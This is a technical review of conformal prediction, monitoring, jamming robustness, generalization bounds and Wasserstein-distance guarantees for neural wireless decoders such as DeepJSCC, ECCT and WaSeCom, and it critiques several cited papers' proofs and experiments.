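Online conformal prediction makes no assumption about the data. After each prediction, the receiver learns the right answer and adjusts a number θ that controls how long the lists are:

θ ← θ + γ(e − α),

where e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.03, a miss raises θ by 0.027 and a success lowers it by 0.003. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, and θ stays level only if 10% of the lists are misses.

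This also gives the proof. After T messages, θ has changed by γ times the difference between the number of misses and αT. If θ stays within a range of width B, the miss rate differs from α by at most B/(γT). For B = 3 and 10,000 messages, the bound is one percentage point.

Cohen and colleagues used this method to predict received signal strength from two sets of radio measurements. Coverage converged to the 90% target, while a network without the correction missed it. The corrected intervals were about 8% wider than that network's.

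*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that online methods mainly give guarantees for the long run, while weighted methods give them at the moment of prediction. A receiver that repeatedly listed every candidate for nine messages and none for the tenth would have exactly 90% long-run coverage without providing any information. An online method could miss 100 messages in a row after a sudden change and still meet its long-run target by covering more of the later messages.

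A bigger obstacle is that calibration requires correct answers. A receiver can soon measure the signal strength it predicted, but it never sees the original of an image it decodes. Pilots and blocks that pass a checksum provide correct answers, but the blocks that pass tend to be the easy ones to decode.

The sender has the original, so it can make the adjustments instead. *Prediction-powered communication with distortion guarantees* (2026) uses online conformal prediction this way to compress text while limiting the distortion of each sequence. On a link that loses packets, the method relies on feedback from the receiver and makes a second adjustment for the losses.

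### Monitoring after deployment

Simeone and colleagues recommend calibrating before deployment, monitoring and adjusting during use, and analysing the records afterwards. The analysis estimates how a different setting or model would have performed on the same link, which helps an engineer find the cause of a failure.

A receiver can monitor coverage by counting misses on pilots that it did not use for calibration. With a 10% miss rate, 1,000 pilots give 100 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so 150 misses would be clear evidence of a problem. With 100 pilots, 15 misses instead of the expected 10 could easily be chance.

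A receiver that checks every second, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each time, will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A running test avoids this buildup. The receiver starts with the number 1, doubles it after each miss, multiplies it by 8/9 after each success, and raises an alarm if it reaches 1,000. If the miss rate is 10% or lower, the number doesn't grow on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the receiver keeps checking. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the number typically reaches 1,000 within about 160 pilots.

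### Attackers

A jammer can defeat conformal prediction by jamming only the data symbols and not the pilots. The calibration scores stay low, so the receiver outputs short lists that may all omit the correct symbol. The coverage guarantee no longer applies because the data symbols are no longer exchangeable with the pilots.

Reweighting doesn't help, because a likelihood ratio needs a fixed distribution for the new conditions. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this argument for language models that see messages chosen by an attacker. The attacker can change the messages after seeing any estimate the defender makes. An online method would still keep the long-run miss rate at 10%, but an attacker could concentrate the misses on the most important messages.

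Adversarially robust conformal prediction adds a safety margin to the threshold. If no permitted disturbance can raise the right answer's score by more than Δ, the receiver raises its threshold by Δ. Every right answer that would have been on the list without the attack then stays on it, so coverage stays at 90%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same principle when a system's own updates change the data it will receive.

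Δ has to come from a worst-case method such as a Lipschitz bound. For the small DeepJSCC decoder with a Lipschitz constant of 6.5, an attacker 20 dB weaker than the signal can raise the root-mean-square error by at most 0.066 per colour value. An engineer could measure the error that 90% of ordinary transmissions stay below and add 0.066. The sum would bound the error from ordinary noise and the attack together for 90% of transmissions. This requires no noise model, but it holds only while the ordinary noise and images resemble the calibration data.

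*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes how robust conformal prediction can also keep its coverage guarantee for every new distribution within a stated distance of the old one. For total variation distance, the receiver adds the distance to the target coverage, so it calibrates for 95% to keep 90% coverage at distances up to 0.05. At a distance of 0.1, it would have to calibrate for 100% and list every candidate. A jammer that disturbs every frame can easily shift the distribution by more than 0.1, so for deliberate interference, a limit on the strength of the disturbance is more useful than a limit on the distance between distributions.

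## Bounds on average error when the channel distribution changes

An engineer can bound a decoder's average error on a changed channel by combining two bounds. A generalization bound limits how far the average error on the training channel can exceed the error on the training samples. A Wasserstein bound limits how much the average error can rise when the channel changes. If both bounds were small, they would certify a decoder on channels it was not trained on. In practice, the generalization bounds are far too large to be useful, and the Wasserstein bounds help only with small or very smooth decoders.

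### From the training samples to the training channel

Suppose a decoder gets 1% of the bits wrong on its training samples. Its error rate on new samples from the same channel is probably higher, because training fitted its weights to the old ones. The difference between the two error rates is called the generalization gap.

If an engineer fixes the weights before drawing m samples, Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that the measured error rate is more than ε too low is at most e^(−2mε²). Training instead picks one decoder out of N possible ones, and the chance that at least one of them looks that much too good is up to N times larger. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

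gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, derived the first bounds of this kind for ECCT. They replace N with a covering number, which is how many networks it takes for every other network to be close to one of them. For a single attention layer, their bound is

gap ≤ 4/√m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) + 12√((L + (2u + 2)d²) ln(18√(md)·BL²)/m).

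L is the number of magnitudes and syndrome bits that enter the network, d is how many numbers represent each of them, and u is the width of the network's hidden layer divided by d. B is a product of limits on the weights and inputs.

Adiga, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Belief Propagation Decoders*, had already done this for neural belief propagation, which turns each iteration of belief propagation into network layers and learns how much weight to give each message. The main term of their bound is

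12√((nv²T + 1)(T + 1) ln(8√(mn)·wvb)/m),

where n is the block length, v the number of parity checks on each bit, T the number of iterations, w the largest weight and b the largest input.

The table gives both bounds for settings from the two studies, with B and w set to 1, b to 10 and u to 4, a common choice for transformers.

| Decoder | Training samples | Bound on the gap | Samples needed for a bound of 1 |
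|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT, 128-bit code, one layer | 12,800 | 48 | 36 million |
| Neural belief propagation, 155-bit code, 3 iterations | 10,000 | 55 | 40 million |
| Neural belief propagation, 100-bit code, 10 iterations | 1 million | 50 | 3.2 billion |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so none of these bounds gives any information. Changing the constants would not help, because they enter only through the logarithm, and even if the logarithm were 1, the bound for ECCT would still be 11. Counting the possible networks gives a smaller bound. This ECCT has about 42,000 weights, and if each takes 32 bits, ln N is about 930,000 and the first formula gives a bound of 6.

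The ECCT proof also has a weak point, because it defines the error rate using hard output bits but treats the outputs as smooth numbers when calculating how much they change with the weights. A hard bit can flip after a tiny change in a weight. The argument does work if the error rate is replaced by the average distance between the network's soft output, a number from 0 to 1, and the correct bit. Every wrong bit has a distance of at least one half, so the bit error rate is at most twice this average.

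Both bounds assume limited inputs, so for Gaussian noise the two studies add the probability that some input exceeds its limit. The formula that Adiga and colleagues print for this term is the probability that no input exceeds its limit, so the correct term is 1 minus their formula.

### What the bounds say about code length and model size

The formulas are more useful for showing what makes the gap grow. For very long codes, both bounds grow with the square root of the block length. They also grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers or iterations. Quadrupling the training set halves them, ignoring the logarithm.

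For ECCT at practical sizes, code length barely affects the bound. Doubling L from 192 to 384 raises it only from 48 to 50, because the 10,240 weights in the attention and hidden layers dominate the sum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that ECCT's parity-check mask on attention tightens the bound. The improvement is small because it appears inside the logarithm. If each position attends to a quarter of the others, the single-layer bound falls by about 2%.

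The measured gaps followed similar trends. For neural belief propagation, Adiga and colleagues found that the gap grew about linearly as the number of iterations increased from 2 to 10 and generally shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 samples. For ECCT, the gap grew with the number of layers and the input length. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that these tests support the general trend but can't confirm the exact growth rates.

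An engineer who wants a numerical bound on the average error should use a test set. With 12,800 fresh frames, the true error rate is at most 0.011 above the measured one with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Simulated frames are easy to generate, so data is scarce only when it has to be recorded from a real channel, and even then it makes sense to keep some of the recordings for testing.

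### Measuring how far a channel has moved

A test on the old channel doesn't cover a new one. To bound the difference, an engineer needs a measure of how far the distribution of received signals has moved. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that samples from one distribution have to move to become samples from the other:

W(P, Q) = min E‖Y − Y′‖,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing a sample Y from P with a sample Y′ from Q. If P always gives 0, and Q gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, half of the samples have to move by 3, so W is 1.5.

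Total variation distance, which bounds the loss of conformal coverage, does not depend on how far samples move. If a noiseless BPSK signal shifts by 0.001, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. The Wasserstein distance suits image decoders because a small shift in the received signal should change the image only slightly.

The bound on average error takes three steps. Suppose that moving the received signal by a distance t changes the error of the decoded image by at most Kt. For each transmitted image, pair every signal that the old channel could deliver with one that the new channel could deliver. The two errors in a pair differ by at most K times the distance between the signals, so the average errors differ by at most K times the average distance. The best pairing gives

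average error on new channel ≤ average error on old channel + K·W.

Both signals in a pair must carry the same image, so W is the distance computed for each image and then averaged. K must also be finite, so the bound applies to pixel errors but not to bit or frame error rates.

### A drop from 10 to 7 dB

Take a link with 256 complex symbols of average power 1. In the noise model that Le and colleagues use for DeepJSCC, the standard deviation on each real axis is 0.224 at 10 dB and 0.316 at 7 dB. One way to pair the two channels is to take a noise vector from the first and stretch it by a factor of 1.41. Each of the 512 axes then moves by 0.092 in the root-mean-square sense, so the Wasserstein distance is at most

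√512 × 0.0922 = 2.09.

The large DeepJSCC decoder had a Lipschitz constant of at most 25.5 after retraining, so its output can move by up to 25.5 × 2.09 = 53.2 on average. Dividing by √3072 for the 3,072 colour values shows that the average root-mean-square pixel error could rise by up to 0.96. This bound is uninformative for pixels between 0 and 1, since even a constant mid-grey image has a smaller error.

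The bound is so loose because it assumes that the decoder magnifies the extra noise 25.5 times in every direction. Consider a linear decoder that magnifies noise this much in one direction and leaves it unchanged in the other 511. If the decoder makes no other errors, its root-mean-square error rises from 0.137 at 10 dB to 0.194 at 7 dB. This increase of 0.057 is a seventeenth of the bound.

The guarantee is much stronger for the small decoder, which has 32 symbols and a Lipschitz bound of 6.5. The same drop in SNR raises its average error by at most 0.087. A decoder with 256 symbols needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.73 to produce both an all-black and an all-white image, and even with that constant the bound would allow a rise of 0.065.

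The bound is loose, but it covers many channels besides noisier Gaussian ones. A distance of 2.09 includes every jammer whose disturbance has at most that average length, about 18 dB weaker than the signal, even if the jammer knows the image and the noise. This includes a jammer who leaves 99 frames alone and adds a disturbance of length 209 to the hundredth, so the average error may stay acceptable while that frame is ruined. A constant phase error of 10° moves the signal by 2.79, which is outside the limit.

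### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution P. Distributionally robust training minimises the largest average loss over all distributions Q within a radius ρ of P:

min over weights of max over W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss].

No program can try every Q, but a duality theorem turns the search over distributions into a search around each sample. In the version based on squared distances, the inner maximum equals

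min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ² + E_P[max over y′ of (loss(y′) − λ‖y′ − y‖²)].

For each received signal y, the bound uses the maximum over y′ of the loss at y′ minus λ times the squared distance from y to y′. If the loss rises by K per unit of distance, the maximum is at distance K/(2λ) and exceeds the loss at y by K²/(4λ). Adding the λρ² term and minimizing over λ gives λ = K/(2ρ) and a total increase of Kρ, the same as in the Lipschitz bound. For a real network the loss may rise more slowly, so the exact worst-case increase can be much smaller than Kρ, but finding it requires solving the inner maximization, which is hard for a deep network.

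*Distributionally Robust Wireless Semantic Communication with Large AI Models* (Le, Wanasekara and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a system called WaSeCom. A semantic encoder and decoder turn an image or sentence into features and back, and a channel encoder and decoder carry the features over the link. Training alternates between these two pairs of networks. The semantic pair learns to withstand altered messages, and the channel pair learns to withstand shifts in the received signal within a radius of 0.1.

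WaSeCom replaces the inner maximum with a smoother quantity, the logarithm of an average of exponentials over random changes to the sample. This quantity can never exceed the maximum, although the study describes it as an upper bound. The training loss may therefore understate the worst case.

### What WaSeCom's theorem proves

The theorem bounds the excess risk for every distribution within the radius. With n training samples and probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

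48C/√n + 2M√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + ε + 2Kρ + |λ − λ*|ρ².

C measures the complexity of the network class, M is the largest possible loss, ε is how far training stopped from the best solution, and λ* is the best value of λ.

Excess risk is the network's loss on the new channel minus the lowest loss that any network of the same design could achieve there. If every network of that design fails on the new channel, the excess risk can be zero even though every image is unrecognisable. An engineer therefore can't use this theorem to find the error itself.

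Le, Wanasekara and colleagues don't calculate the bound for the large transformers in WaSeCom. They do calculate C for a linear model with p parameters, as 1.5√p times some constants, and call the result practically meaningful. With those constants set to 1, the first term of the bound alone is 72√(p/n). If losses lie between 0 and 1, the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 can therefore give a bound below 1 only if the model has 11 parameters or fewer.

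The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. The theorem requires λ to be at least K/ρ, which is 10K for a radius ρ of 0.1. In the experiments λ started at 1, which is large enough only if K is at most 0.1. Nobody can check ε for a deep network, because training may stop far from the best solution.

### What WaSeCom's experiments measured

The image tests used CIFAR-10 at SNRs from 0 to 30 dB, with plain Gaussian noise and with Rayleigh fading. Le, Wanasekara and colleagues compared WaSeCom with DeepJSCC and with DeepSC-RI, a transformer system built to resist altered images. On unaltered images at high SNR, the three systems performed about equally well. When a gradient attack altered the images strongly, DeepJSCC's quality fell quickly at SNRs below 10 dB, and WaSeCom's fell least.

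The text tests compared WaSeCom with an earlier transformer system, DeepSC, on sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They were scored with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences match the original and is 1 for a perfect match. At 0 dB under Rayleigh fading, WaSeCom scored about 0.55 and DeepSC 0.50. With Gaussian noise alone, the scores were 0.50 and 0.45. Both systems did better under fading, which is odd because fading is normally the harder channel. With attacked sentences and fading, WaSeCom's lead grew to between 0.10 and 0.15 at 30 dB.

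These gains were measured, but they don't follow from the theorem. On the 256-symbol link above, a radius of 0.1 covers only a drop from 10 dB to 9.83 dB, while the tests spanned 30 dB. It's also unclear how much robust training contributed, because none of the competing systems was the same network with ordinary training. Part of the lead may come from WaSeCom's larger pretrained models. WaSeCom was also trained on the same kind of gradient attack that the tests used.

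### A proposal to combine verifiers with Wasserstein bounds

In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) propose using neural network verifiers to supply the Lipschitz constant. Under their certificate, the average loss on a new distribution is at most the old average plus ρ × K_loss × K_network. They assume covariate shift, in which only the inputs change.

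The certificate is false as stated. Suppose the right answer is 0 for an input of 0.49 and 1 for an input of 0.51. In the old data, 99% of the inputs are 0.49 and 1% are 0.51, and in the new data these shares are reversed. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.0196. A network that always outputs 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the certificate guarantees that its error rate stays at 1%, but the rate rises to 99%.

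The proof goes wrong where it compares the losses at two inputs using the first input's right answers for both. The bound above for image decoders avoids this by pairing only signals that carry the same image. Gokavarapu and colleagues do the same in their one-dimensional example, where each sample keeps its label as it moves. So their idea can work if the distance is measured between signals with the same right answer, or if it also counts changes in the answer.

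The link to verifiers also needs a correction, because one lemma divides the range of a network's output by the radius of the input region and treats the result as a Lipschitz bound. A function can have a small range and still be steep. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) has a range of only 0.02 but a slope of up to 10, and ReLU networks can produce zigzags with the same property. A verifier would have to bound the slope directly, or the engineer could use the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

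The paper's examples are a linear model, a ReLU network described only by its size, and a sum of two simple functions. The paper includes no experiment with a trained decoder or a radio channel, so its proposal is best read as a template that still needs a correct proof.

### Who chooses the radius

An engineer can choose the radius from a requirement, as in the 3 dB example. The guarantee then covers the stated change, but it does not establish whether the real channel stays within that change.

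The alternative is to estimate the distance from recordings of the old and new channels. With 512 real axes, this fails unless the estimate relies on a model of the noise. At 10 dB, two independent noise vectors from the same channel are typically 7.2 apart, and the closest of 10,000 recorded vectors is usually more than 6 away. Comparing the two sets of recordings directly would therefore give a distance above 6 even if the channel had not changed, which is about three times the true distance caused by a 3 dB drop. Gokavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that bounds on estimated radii depend on the dimension, and Le, Wanasekara and colleagues list the need for a known radius among WaSeCom's limitations.

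Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address part of the problem by defining separate measures for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. They provide estimators for both measures, with guarantees on their accuracy. The definitions also work when the new data include inputs that never occurred in the old data, where earlier bounds fail. For a radio link, estimating the second measure requires known transmissions such as pilots.

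A receiver can avoid the high dimension by estimating only the SNR and using the Gaussian formula to calculate the distance. This takes few pilots, but the guarantee depends on the noise being Gaussian, so it no longer covers an unknown jammer.

### Training and testing at many SNRs

The common alternative is to train on many channel conditions. *A survey of domain generalization in AI-enabled semantic communication* (Zia, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of data augmentation alongside meta-learning, adversarial training and robust optimisation. Such training usually helps, but it provides no guarantee by itself. The large DeepJSCC decoder was trained on a range that included both 7 and 10 dB, but its certified error limit was still above 1 until Le and colleagues retrained it for smoothness.

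When an engineer can simulate the changed channel, testing on it gives a far better guarantee than the Wasserstein bound alone. With 10,000 test images at 7 dB, the average root-mean-square error on that channel is at most 0.012 above the measured average, with 95% confidence.

Together, the two methods can also cover a range of SNRs. For the large decoder, with a Lipschitz constant of 25.5, changing the noise's standard deviation by 0.00096 changes the average error by at most 0.01. Testing 49 evenly spaced noise levels between 10 and 7 dB puts every noise level in that range within 0.00096 of a tested one. With 10,000 images at each level, all 49 true averages are at most 0.019 above the measured ones, with 95% confidence. The average error at any SNR in the range, or for any mixture of them, is therefore at most 0.03 above the highest measured average. This takes 490,000 decoder runs and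 assumes Gaussian noise, images like those in the test set and a Lipschitz constant that is not an underestimate.
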